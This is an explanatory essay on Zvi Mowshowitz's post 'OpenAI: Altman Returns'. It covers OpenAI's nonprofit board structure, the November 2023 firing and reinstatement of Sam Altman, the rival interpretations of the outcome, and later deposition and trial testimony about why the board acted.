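# Zvi Mowshowitz's "OpenAI: Altman Returns" and what the November 2023 crisis settled

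## The firing, the deal and the post

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later he had a deal to return, and by the end of the month he was formally back in the job, under a three-person board with two new members. "OpenAI: Altman Returns" is a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on artificial intelligence. He collects what the main participants said when the new arrangement took effect, comments on their statements, and argues that it was too early to know how things would turn out. His argument depends on some unusual facts about how OpenAI worked in 2023 and on the order of events that November.

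### A charity with a company underneath

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2019, as Fortune (2023) recounted, its leaders had concluded that the research would require very large sums of money, and they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns.

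The nonprofit OpenAI, Inc., a tax-exempt charity with a board of directors, managed a limited partnership, OpenAI LP, as its general partner. Investors and employees were the limited partners, who put in money or work and took a share of the returns. OpenAI wrote in its description of the partnership that it negotiated a cap on returns with each limited partner in advance and that anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including payouts.

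Microsoft, the largest investor, was a minority owner of a company that the partnership majority-owned, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, an article on a Columbia University law blog. The outsiders and employees who invested in the partnership had signed an agreement accepting that the nonprofit's board would govern the business and that the business would serve the nonprofit's charitable purposes. Microsoft had pledged $13 billion by November 2023, but it had no seat on the board and no vote on who ran OpenAI.

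Shareholders elect an ordinary company's directors and can vote them out. A charity has no shareholders, so OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues and successors. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (2023), the post he wrote just before "Altman Returns", Mowshowitz described such a board as "answerable to no one" and observed that whoever holds a majority for one meeting can take full control of it. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. "Answerable to no one" is a slight overstatement, because state attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI later spent nearly a year in talks with those of California and Delaware before it could change its structure in 2025. But no investor, customer or employee could formally overrule the directors.

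This arrangement was very rare. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) call directors of this type "self-appointed mission guardians". The firm raises money from profit-seeking investors, and the guardians decide how much of the profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter find only one earlier case in which such guardians could override investors, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever, and they judge that experiment a failure.

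The board had nearly absolute authority on paper but could use it only in narrow ways. Directors supervise the chief executive, who hires engineers, signs contracts and decides which products ship and when, and they learn much of what they know about this work from him. They could object to a launch or a deal, but if he went ahead anyway, the remaining step was to dismiss him. For this reason Mowshowitz argued in "The Battle of the Board" that hiring and firing the chief executive, together with choosing new directors, was the board's "only real power". He thought this was a serious flaw. Dismissal is disruptive and expensive, and a chief executive who knows this can make his own removal more painful or bet that the board will not dare.

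The board had other formal rights. Directors without a stake voted on payouts, and under OpenAI's published rules the board decided when the organisation had achieved artificial general intelligence. That decision would have ended Microsoft's licence to any later technology. Neither right was much help to directors who no longer trusted the chief executive, so Mowshowitz's description holds for the November 2023 dispute.

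The board had six members that autumn. Three others had left during 2023 and had not been replaced, so changing one or two seats could decide who had the majority. Altman was a director, as were Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chair, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors, who did not work for OpenAI and held no equity in it, were Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

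### 17 to 29 November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors, four of the board's six members, removed Altman. They wrote in OpenAI's announcement that day that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example, and much of what lay behind the phrase came out only later. They also made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and removed Brockman as chair but kept him on as an employee. Brockman, whom the others had not consulted, quit within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

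Altman told the technology site The Verge that some of the directors phoned him on Saturday, the morning after the board fired him, to ask whether he would consider coming back. Murati tried to rehire both him and Brockman during her two days in charge. On Sunday 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Shear was the board's third choice, after Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, and Alex Wang of Scale AI.

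Late that Sunday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. This gave OpenAI employees a way to resign in protest without giving up their work, since Microsoft now had Altman as well as plenty of money and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology.

The staff letter came on Monday 20 November. Its signatories threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They accused the directors of endangering the nonprofit's mission and of telling OpenAI's management that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Press reports give different numbers of signatures, mostly because people went on signing all day. Fortune (2023) reported early on that more than 500 of 700 employees had signed. Gordon (2023), in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*, put the number at 700. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board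 stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) has the most complete count, with 747 of 770 employees, or 97 per cent, signing by the end of Monday. Some other accounts give 745.

Sutskever was one of the signatories. He had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, and the press generally took him for its ringleader. On Monday he wrote publicly that he regretted his part in it, that he had "never intended to harm OpenAI", and that he would do what he could to reunite the company. That left only three directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, holding out against nearly the entire staff and the main investor.

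Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI. In "The Battle of the Board", Mowshowitz wrote that this threat did much to make a compromise possible.

On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive with a new "initial board". Some reports date the announcement to the 22nd because it was already early that morning on the American east coast. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. Shear, who had been chief executive for about two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased".

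The initial board had three members. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair. Larry Summers was an economist and former US Treasury Secretary. D'Angelo stayed on from the old board, where he had voted to fire Altman. Gruber (2023), on the blog Daring Fireball, quoted reporting that their main task was to vet and appoint a larger board of up to nine people, and that both Microsoft and Altman hoped to have seats on it. In November 2026, Taylor was still chair and D'Angelo was still a director, but OpenAI's *Our structure* page no longer listed Summers as a director.

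The agreement in principle took another eight days to become formal. *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported that on Wednesday 29 November OpenAI confirmed Altman as chief executive, Murati as chief technology officer again, and the three directors. Toner resigned the same day. Sutskever also lost his seat, and Altman wrote only that they were "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI". Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board, which was more than it had had on 17 November and less than it had reportedly asked for. In messages that OpenAI published, Altman told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee or customer, and Taylor promised that a committee of the board would oversee a review of what had happened. On 8 December Taylor named WilmerHale as the law firm that would carry out the review.

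### Mowshowitz's post

Mowshowitz writes long, frequent commentary on AI news for his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase. He reposts most of it on LessWrong, a discussion forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since well before ChatGPT. He thinks AI could end very badly for humanity, and he judges the people who run AI companies largely by that concern. He also had some experience as a board member. A commenter from Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, mentioned under "The Battle of the Board" that Mowshowitz sat on the board of Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, the charity through which it receives donations. He had no inside position at OpenAI and worked from press reports and public statements.

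"Altman Returns" dates from 30 November 2023. In it, Mowshowitz writes that the new board is in place "as of this morning" and quotes the statement Toner issued the day before. OpenAI had made its own announcement on the afternoon of the 29th.

"Altman Returns" was the third post in a series. The first, "OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend", came out on the Monday of the staff letter. It compiled what outsiders knew so far, and Mowshowitz deliberately held back from interpreting it. "The Battle of the Board" followed on 22 November, within hours of the agreement in principle, and gives his explanation of why the board acted and what each side wanted. "Altman Returns" responds to the settlement but adds little to that explanation. Mowshowitz tells readers of the earlier two posts that nothing in it should surprise them, and that he is gathering the statements and reactions in one place "for future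 ease of reference". In 2024, in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, he named "The Battle of the Board" as the central statement of his view and the other two as places to find further information.

Most of the post consists of four statements, which Mowshowitz quotes at length and annotates. In the first, Altman thanked nearly everyone involved, including the directors who had fired him, and set out three priorities: research and safety work, then products, then the new board's work on its own membership, governance and the review. Mowshowitz admired the tone and dwelt on Altman's remark that the leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". He also quotes Altman's interview with The Verge, in which Altman would not discuss the cause of the dispute but conceded that the governance structure "had a problem" that would take a long time to fix. Taylor promised a larger and more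 diverse board, the review, and an enhanced governance structure, but did not say what would change in that structure. Mowshowitz wanted stronger wording on the review. He thought Summers's statement had "exactly zero content". Toner, in her resignation statement, wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to supervise the company and denied any wish to slow OpenAI's work.

Mowshowitz then wrote that he thought OpenAI's board could still fire its chief executive, and that it should be able to. In a shorter note on possible directors, he discussed a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, to appoint Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Mowshowitz worried that Altman would steer Graham too easily and that Graham would treat OpenAI as a normal business, but he liked the idea if everyone counted the seat as one of Altman's. He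 also called Shear a "clearly great consensus pick", though OpenAI appointed neither Shear nor Graham.

The crisis did not change OpenAI's $86 billion valuation in a planned share sale. The AI critic Gary Marcus said the company had never been worth that much. Mowshowitz replied that he would gladly invest at that price if he could and if he thought it ethical, but he granted that the valuation would not have held if the board had succeeded in removing Altman the way it tried to. In a last note, he responded to Graham's complaint that people who criticise an action for its "optics" are avoiding the question of whether it was actually bad. Mowshowitz answered, with the old board in mind, that looking bad can itself do damage.

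Mowshowitz says he is leaving out two subjects. The first is Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), an OpenAI research project. On 22 November, Reuters reported that some people at the company thought it might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, and that staff researchers had written to the board about it before the firing. For a few days this was a popular explanation of the crisis. Mowshowitz did not believe that Q* had played a substantive part, and Platformer reported in *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* that the board had never received such a letter. The second and larger omission is how good or bad Altman had been for AI safety.

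## What the outcome meant: three readings

By 30 November 2023 the terms of the settlement were public, but people disagreed about what they meant. Mowshowitz thought the outcome was still open. OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft described it as the start of repairing a company that the board had nearly destroyed. Several commentators, and later Elon Musk in court, argued that Altman and Microsoft had simply won, and that the nonprofit had turned out to have no real control.

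### An open outcome

Mowshowitz gave most of his reasons in "The Battle of the Board". He saw the crisis as a fight for control of the board, which he believed Altman had started, so he judged the deal by who now held the seats. He wrote that Altman "very much did not get an obviously controlled board". D'Angelo had already voted to fire Altman once. Summers had a reputation for accepting unwelcome conclusions and, according to Mowshowitz, links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who worry about AI. The claim about those links is the weakest part of the case, because the post offers no evidence for it, and a reader asked what evidence there was.

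The rest of the argument depends on how the reader sees OpenAI. Someone who thinks it is Altman's company, to run for profit as he likes, will expect any sensible director to take his side. Someone who takes the nonprofit's charter seriously, and suspects that the old board had real grievances, can expect Taylor and Summers to find the same problems. They might then build a larger board that could check Altman, with more experience than the old one and without its ruined relations with the staff. Mowshowitz's conclusion that the fight was "far from over" assumes the second view.

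Reporting from the time partly supports him. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign, according to Platformer. By holding out for a few days, the old board kept D'Angelo in his seat, won a say in choosing the new directors and secured the investigation.

In "Altman Returns", Mowshowitz went through the official statements for clues about the future board, the review and the new structure. Taylor's message worried him most. He thought its wording on the review made it more likely that the new directors would never get a true explanation, or would get one and keep it to themselves. He did not say which words he meant, but Altman and Toner both wrote of an "independent review", while Taylor promised an "independent committee of the Board" to oversee "a review". Taylor also promised to "enhance the governance structure", which Mowshowitz thought could turn out to be "exactly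 what we need" or "a rubber stamp". He guessed that Taylor was meeting questions about AI safety for the first time. He thought it was good news that Microsoft would get only an observer and that other investors would presumably get no seats.

Mowshowitz found nothing to interpret in Summers's statement. He thought Toner's statement hinted at further details about the firing. He suspected that most of the people loudly demanding an explanation were relieved that she did not give one, though he had no evidence.

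Mowshowitz called Altman's message as good as such a statement can be, but added that "such statements cannot be relied upon". He was pleased that Altman had told The Verge that designing good governance was "not a one week question", after a week of artificial deadlines. Altman had also spent several hours with D'Angelo and said he wanted a customer's voice on the board, a generous way to treat a possible conflict of interest.

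Calling an outcome open is rarely wrong, but Mowshowitz gave the claim some content by naming things readers could check later: who joined the board, whether the investigation was robust, and whether Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman systems, got the resources they needed. By March 2024 he had taken a harsher view.

### A board under repair

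Altman, Taylor, Shear and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all welcomed the new board. In the post that Gordon quoted on 22 November, Altman wrote that he was looking forward to returning "with the new board and w satya's support". Nadella had been asking for changes since the Monday of the staff letter, when he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad", as Fortune reported. After the deal he called the new board "a first essential step" towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance" (Meyer, 2023, *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*). Shear's approval is perhaps the most informative of the four, because the directors who fired Altman had hired Shear. Mowshowitz treated it as strong evidence that this was the least bad deal available, including for safety.

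This view can hold even if Altman was partly at fault. Four directors removed the head of a company with 770 employees without preparing the staff, the main investor or a lasting successor, and within three days they nearly lost almost the whole workforce. Platformer thought the story might have further twists, but even it basically agreed that the board had "disqualified itself from governing the most important company of its generation".

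The board's membership had also changed. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, but by the time of the firing it had arguably tilted away from the corporate side. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had left in March. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board and Summers had run the US Treasury, so staff and investors were more likely to listen if the two of them ever had bad news about Altman.

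None of the four claimed that the repair was finished. Taylor's stated aim was for users, customers, employees, partners and community members to trust that OpenAI would "continue to thrive", which is a standard of stability. OpenAI's charter put the board's duty to humanity first, and a board that takes this duty seriously may one day have to do something that staff, customers and investors all hate. Under the old structure, the board's main tool for doing so was a surprise dismissal, which is why Nadella wanted fewer surprises and why other people wanted the board to keep that tool.

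### A victory for Altman and Microsoft

Meyer concluded that it "looks like the money won". He expected Nadella to meet less resistance to moving fast. He also pointed out that the deal spared Microsoft some trouble with regulators, since hiring nearly all of OpenAI's staff would have looked much like a merger.

Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic made a similar argument in "The Money Always Wins", which the blogger Jason Kottke quoted at length. Warzel called the outcome "the triumph of a Bay Area operator and dealmaker over OpenAI's charter". Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of computing power, which Microsoft used as leverage to reopen negotiations. It also offered Altman and Brockman a research group of their own, which protected both Altman and Microsoft whatever happened. If the two men went back to OpenAI, Microsoft would keep its access to the company's technology,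 and if they did not, it could absorb the company.

Others drew a lesson about nonprofits in general. Legal scholar Katharina Pistor argued in Project Syndicate's *In AI, Capital Wins Again* that OpenAI's nonprofit had "failed spectacularly to keep its for-profit offspring on a leash", and that capital usually wins such contests. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in Scientific American, said OpenAI had proved "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism".

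Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and says he gave most of its early funding, turned this view into a legal claim. His *Complaint* (2024), filed in San Francisco on 29 February, alleges that Altman "hand-picked" the new directors with Microsoft's blessing and that OpenAI's checks and balances "collapsed overnight". It describes Microsoft's leverage in more detail than the journalists did. At the time of the firing, Microsoft had paid only a fraction of what it had promised, and OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft's cloud computers. A lawyer for OpenAI warned Toner that the directors might face claims from investors if the company failed, although investors had accepted from the start that the mission came before their returns.

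Musk also explained how a friendly board would benefit Microsoft. If the board found that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, Microsoft would lose its licence to later technology, and directors who knew little about AI and were close to Microsoft could delay that finding indefinitely. He filed a second complaint in August 2024, and HackerNoon's *Elon Musk v OpenAI* (2024) reproduces the part headed "Defendants Seize then Neuter OpenAI, Inc.'s Board".

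These are allegations by a man who by then owned a competing AI company, and his lawyers made the central one "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. The claim that Altman hand-picked the board fits badly with some of the facts. D'Angelo had voted to fire Altman, which the first complaint leaves out when it introduces him as "a tech CEO and entrepreneur". Taylor was not purely Altman's choice either. Platformer reported that the old board had talked to him about a seat before the crisis, though the directors could not agree on any new member.

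Mowshowitz's post leaves out a detail that does help Musk's case. In the full message that OpenAI published, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers, along with Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky and the former OpenAI director Will Hurd, for having "put their lives on hold" to help during the crisis. Two of the three people who would now supervise Altman had apparently helped to settle the dispute over his return. A mediator talks to both sides, so this would not make them his allies, but it would mean they were not new to the dispute when they became his supervisors.

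### Could the board still fire Altman?

Altman used to cite the board's power over him as a reason to trust OpenAI. "No one person should be trusted here," he told Bloomberg in the summer of 2023. "The board can fire me. I think that's important." On the weekend of the firing, Fortune (2023) quoted the interview and reported Gary Marcus's view that it was a bad sign if anyone could overpower the board so easily.

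Mowshowitz quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about threats to humanity's survival, using Altman's own words against him. Ord wrote that the crisis had "exploded the myth that Sam Altman's incredible power faces any accountability" and that "we now know the board *can't* fire him". He meant that the board could not make a dismissal last. Legally, the board could fire Altman, since it did so and nobody had a formal veto.

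Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thought even this went too far. He argued that people had learned only that the staff trusted Altman enough to reject his dismissal "absent some good supporting arguments from the board". Whether the staff would have accepted the dismissal if given good arguments was "untested", so he thought nobody should greatly lower their estimate of the board's power.

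Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee with a large Twitter following, said that the board has a "red button" but must explain how pressing it benefits humanity, or employees, customers and partners will revolt. Roon believed that the staff would not have united behind a move to Microsoft if the directors had shown "even a modicum of respect or good reasoning".

Mowshowitz agreed with both of them. He thought the old board had botched the firing and that its members made easy targets. He predicted "a very different outcome" if Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo decided to fire Altman after an investigation, though he did not expect them to try.

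Some evidence supports Bensinger's view. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, Murati and other executives told the directors at one meeting after the firing that they had 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. So an explanation might still have been enough at that point. Shear, who had no history with Altman's management team, also wanted one.

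Other evidence favours Ord. By Monday, staff were demanding in their letter that the board resign and Altman return, and they were no longer asking for an explanation. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing came shortly before a planned share sale. In a later post about an interview with Toner, Mowshowitz wondered why directors who had been considering the firing for over a month had timed it so badly. Even good reasons for removing Altman would not have compensated employees if the sale was lost. Microsoft was also offering them jobs at the same salary. Platformer doubted that the investigation could easily find anything that would justify Altman's removal to the staff.

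Roon's condition is also harder to meet than it sounds. In "The Battle of the Board" Mowshowitz guessed that the directors had many small reasons to distrust Altman and no single decisive one. When a board gives ten such examples, people tend to judge the whole case by the weakest, and the board may also create legal trouble for itself. If Mowshowitz was right, the directors could have had good reasons and still failed to persuade the staff. A rule that boards must convince employees a dismissal is justified would then protect a chief executive best when the complaint is a gradual loss of trust, as it was here.

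The events of November cannot settle the argument, because Ord and Bensinger would both expect an unexplained firing to fail. They disagree about whether a firing would succeed if the board gave good reasons for it, and nobody tried that. Prediction markets do not help much either. For long stretches of that week, bettors put the chance of Altman's quick return well below half. This might suggest that the dismissal could easily have held, but the bettors may not have known how firmly Microsoft and the staff supported him.

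The old board's failures also don't show what a new board could do. Taylor and Summers had the standing that Toner and McCauley lacked, which supports Mowshowitz's prediction. But the staff now knew that a mass threat to resign works, and any future director would know it too.

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, defended the board regardless of who would win such a fight. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, the board was right to "pull the plug on a false signal of supervision". Outsiders worry less about a powerful company when they believe a board is watching it. If the chief executive has made supervision impossible, directors who stay on and say nothing help maintain that false belief. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that such directors have a duty to force the issue even when nothing else is wrong.

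Critch and Ord can both be right. If the board never had any real power over Altman, the failed firing at least made that public, after he had spent months telling people the opposite. That does not excuse how the directors handled it. It is also a reason to be wary of the repaired board, since three well-known directors who could not remove Altman would give more convincing false assurance than the old board did.

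### Would OpenAI have been fine without him?

Altman remarked that the leadership team was ready to run the company without him. Mowshowitz firmly concluded from this that "OpenAI would have been fine" if everyone involved had chosen to carry on without Altman.

His readers were not convinced. One answered that chief executives say this sort of thing to be nice to their teams, and that nobody else would be as good at raising money. Another thought Altman was talking to investors, who might fear that the coming review would force him out again. A third found it strange that the company could supposedly run without him when it had almost fallen apart within two working days of his leaving.

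The readers have the stronger argument. A returning chief executive has good reason to flatter the people who stood by him, and in the same passage Altman credits himself with choosing and training them well. Mowshowitz relied on this statement even though he warned a few lines later that such statements are unreliable. His argument also depends mostly on its "if". The deputies may well have had the skill to run OpenAI, but many of them, like nearly all of the staff, had threatened to leave.

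His comment on OpenAI's $86 billion valuation is more careful. He granted that the valuation would not have survived a successful firing, but he would still have called it cheap if Altman had stepped down because of ill health, with an orderly handover. This separates the loss of Altman from the damage done by a fight over him, a distinction missing in the argument from the leadership team.

The valuation is weak evidence on either point. Musk's first complaint put it at nearly $80 billion. Mowshowitz thought private valuations are fairly arbitrary and depend on bargaining positions and the story that buyers and sellers agree to tell. The price held after the crisis, but by then Altman was back, so investors never had to decide what OpenAI was worth without him.

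## Why the board fired Altman: the LessWrong account and the later testimony

Whether a more respected board could remove Altman depends partly on why the old board fired him. In "Altman Returns", Mowshowitz wrote that "we have a relatively clear picture of what happened". He had described it in "The Battle of the Board", before any director had explained their reasons in detail.

### The account in "The Battle of the Board"

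In Mowshowitz's telling, Altman wanted OpenAI to work for now like an ordinary technology company in partnership with Microsoft, and over the years he had hired people who shared that aim and were loyal to him. The three independent directors accepted that OpenAI had to sell products to raise money, but wanted it to move more carefully and avoid feeding a race with other companies. Altman could count on two of the six votes, his own and Brockman's, and was confident that Sutskever would not back an attempt to fire him.

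In October 2023 Toner published "Decoding Intentions" with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. The paper is about costly signals, which are actions that make a promise believable because breaking it would hurt whoever made it. It compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, and gave Anthropic more credit for showing that it took safety seriously. It also blamed the release of ChatGPT for setting off a race. Mowshowitz thought both points were plainly true and that the paper was too obscure to have harmed anyone much.

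Altman disagreed. In an email reported by The New York Times, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner and that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's use of data. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic work. According to the same report, senior people at OpenAI, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board.

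Mowshowitz believed that Altman was using the paper as a pretext to remove Toner and would then have reshaped the rest of the board. Her removal would have left five directors, so Altman and Brockman would have needed only one more vote for a majority, which could appoint new directors. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the same argument in a comment that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog the same day. Gwern thought a temporary majority would have let Altman fill the empty seats with allies and keep control for good. Gwern added that the directors knew this too, which was why they had been unable to agree on any new members.

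On this account, the independent directors could wait for Altman to take over or, if Sutskever joined them, fire him first. Thanksgiving would give them a few quiet days for the handover. Mowshowitz listed other grievances they might have had, including Altman's attempt to raise Saudi money for a chip company and price cuts that made OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft. But he called the treatment of Toner "a smoking gun". He admitted that nobody outside knew the board's motives, and wrote only that Altman's move "likely played a part".

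This made the other explanations popular at the time unlikely, including the Q* rumour, which Mowshowitz dismissed, and a plan to slow OpenAI down, which Toner denied. "Altman Returns" also reports that Murati had told The Verge the dispute had nothing to do with safety. Mowshowitz did not describe the firing as a coup by effective altruists either, and in a November 2025 post he wrote that Altman's side had made the movement a scapegoat.

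In that later post he also recalled saying at the time that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" and was about "ordinary business issues". This simplifies what he wrote in 2023. "The Battle of the Board" describes a fight over OpenAI's direction as well as its board, and the directors' caution about AI is a large part of why they would have minded losing that fight.

### Reception and objections

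One LessWrong reader thought Mowshowitz was "correctly identifying a lot of what's going on in real time". Another called the post interesting and useful speculation, but complained that it "reads as a reporting of facts".

One commenter objected to the heading "Altman started it", writing that nobody outside knew who had started the fight and that most of the people involved might not know either. Another objected that Mowshowitz relied too heavily on one New York Times story. This reader wrote that the paper and the email were probably real, but that the newspaper had only implied that they set off the crisis, and "this post depends on that implication being true".

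The objection was fair, and the newspaper story partly supports it. Willison summarised the story as describing a board that had been fighting for over a year, partly over who should replace departed members. The story also compared Sutskever's frustration with an episode in 2021, when the scientist who went on to form Anthropic and several colleagues asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and left. It is hard to trace a feud that old to a paper published in October 2023.

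Some readers doubted that the directors had only two choices. They said four of the six directors could have taken Altman or Brockman off the board, added members of their own, or criticised Altman publicly while keeping him as chief executive. Others replied that Altman would have tried again, and that the four had agreed only briefly, as Sutskever's change of sides showed. One commenter suspected that the directors never called a meeting of all six because they feared Altman would persuade one of them to change sides.

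Readers also argued about whether Toner should have published the paper. One reader could not imagine any board tolerating a member who publicly criticised the organisation, and thought Altman's reaction was normal. Several others, including people with experience of nonprofit boards, said they knew organisations that allowed it. If the first reader was right, Altman's rebuke was much less damning than Mowshowitz thought.

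In March 2024 Mowshowitz still considered the account "broadly accurate", and he had one new piece of evidence. Altman had apologised for how he treated a former director he believed was harming OpenAI, and Mowshowitz reasonably took that director to be Toner.

The New York Times had reported that Murati and Sutskever both took complaints about Altman to directors in October 2023, and that some directors feared the two would leave. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the main reason for the firing, because a board afraid of losing Murati and Sutskever would be unlikely to risk losing Altman. Murati denied approaching the board. She said directors had come to her, and that she had told them only what she had already told Altman. Mowshowitz thought her denial and the newspaper's wording could both be technically true, but he underestimated how much of the case against Altman came from her.

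### Sutskever's memo

In a deposition for Musk v. Altman on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors, after they had discussed Altman with him. He thought D'Angelo had most likely requested it, by asking whether Sutskever had screenshots. Sutskever began the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

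Sutskever sent the memo about Altman as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He said he did not send it to Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the directors. His explanation is close to the LessWrong commenter's guess about the missing meeting.

The memo is good evidence of what the directors had heard, but much weaker evidence that all of it was true. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He also relied on her for a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked him about it. Sutskever accepted, without checking, her word that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he did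 not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. But when the lawyer asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

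He also had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. He still owned a stake in the company, which he valued at about $7 billion at the trial (Wang 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. If anything, this makes his testimony against its chief executive more believable.

### Distrust, oversight and safety

At the trial in May 2026, the former directors gave much the same reasons as in their one-sentence explanation of November 2023. Toner said there was "no one single cause", according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, according to The Mendocino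 Voice (2026). "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said.

These four witnesses' accounts are not fully independent. Murati supplied much of Sutskever's memo, and the memo and her conversations with directors informed Toner and McCauley. But the directors had seen some things for themselves. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is hardly neutral, but she and Toner agree on this point.

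Murati gave the most direct account of how Altman dealt with his executives. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". She said he had undermined her and was at times deceptive. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. Her testimony therefore supports the directors' complaint about Altman, but not their decision to fire him.

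Altman disputed the complaint. Wang reported that he testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and blamed "misunderstandings". According to The Mendocino Voice, he would not concede under cross-examination that the directors had fired him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. The jury found for OpenAI on Musk's claims about its charitable purpose, but the verdict did not settle whether Altman had lied to his directors.

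Both sides agree that trust had broken down, as the WilmerHale review found in 2024. None of this testimony suggests that the directors fired Altman to slow OpenAI down, so Mowshowitz's account holds up well on that point.

The firing had some connection to safety. Murati testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo, a model OpenAI released that November, did not need the company's safety review, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. The memo included a version of this story, but Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or what Altman had wanted. If Murati is right, the complaint was about honesty, but the alleged lie concerned a safety check. McCauley also said the board's oversight mattered more because the stakes for AI safety were about to rise.

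Sutskever's deposition gave new material to people who suspected a coup by effective altruists or by Anthropic. He said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly over practical obstacles. As Mowshowitz noted, Toner has said that Sutskever's version is untrue and that the episode was unconnected to the rest of events. Even in Sutskever's version, the talks came after the firing and do not show why the directors voted for it. His own complaints were about how Altman managed people.

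### Who moved first

The testimony fits less well with the claim that Altman started the fight. Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for "at least a year", though he would not call it planning because removal was not feasible for most of that time. He was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and a series of departures produced that majority. The small board, which Mowshowitz had seen mainly as Altman's opportunity to take control, also gave Sutskever a chance to remove him.

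On 19 November 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever and Altman had been "increasingly at odds" about several matters. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) published the message, an exhibit in the trial.

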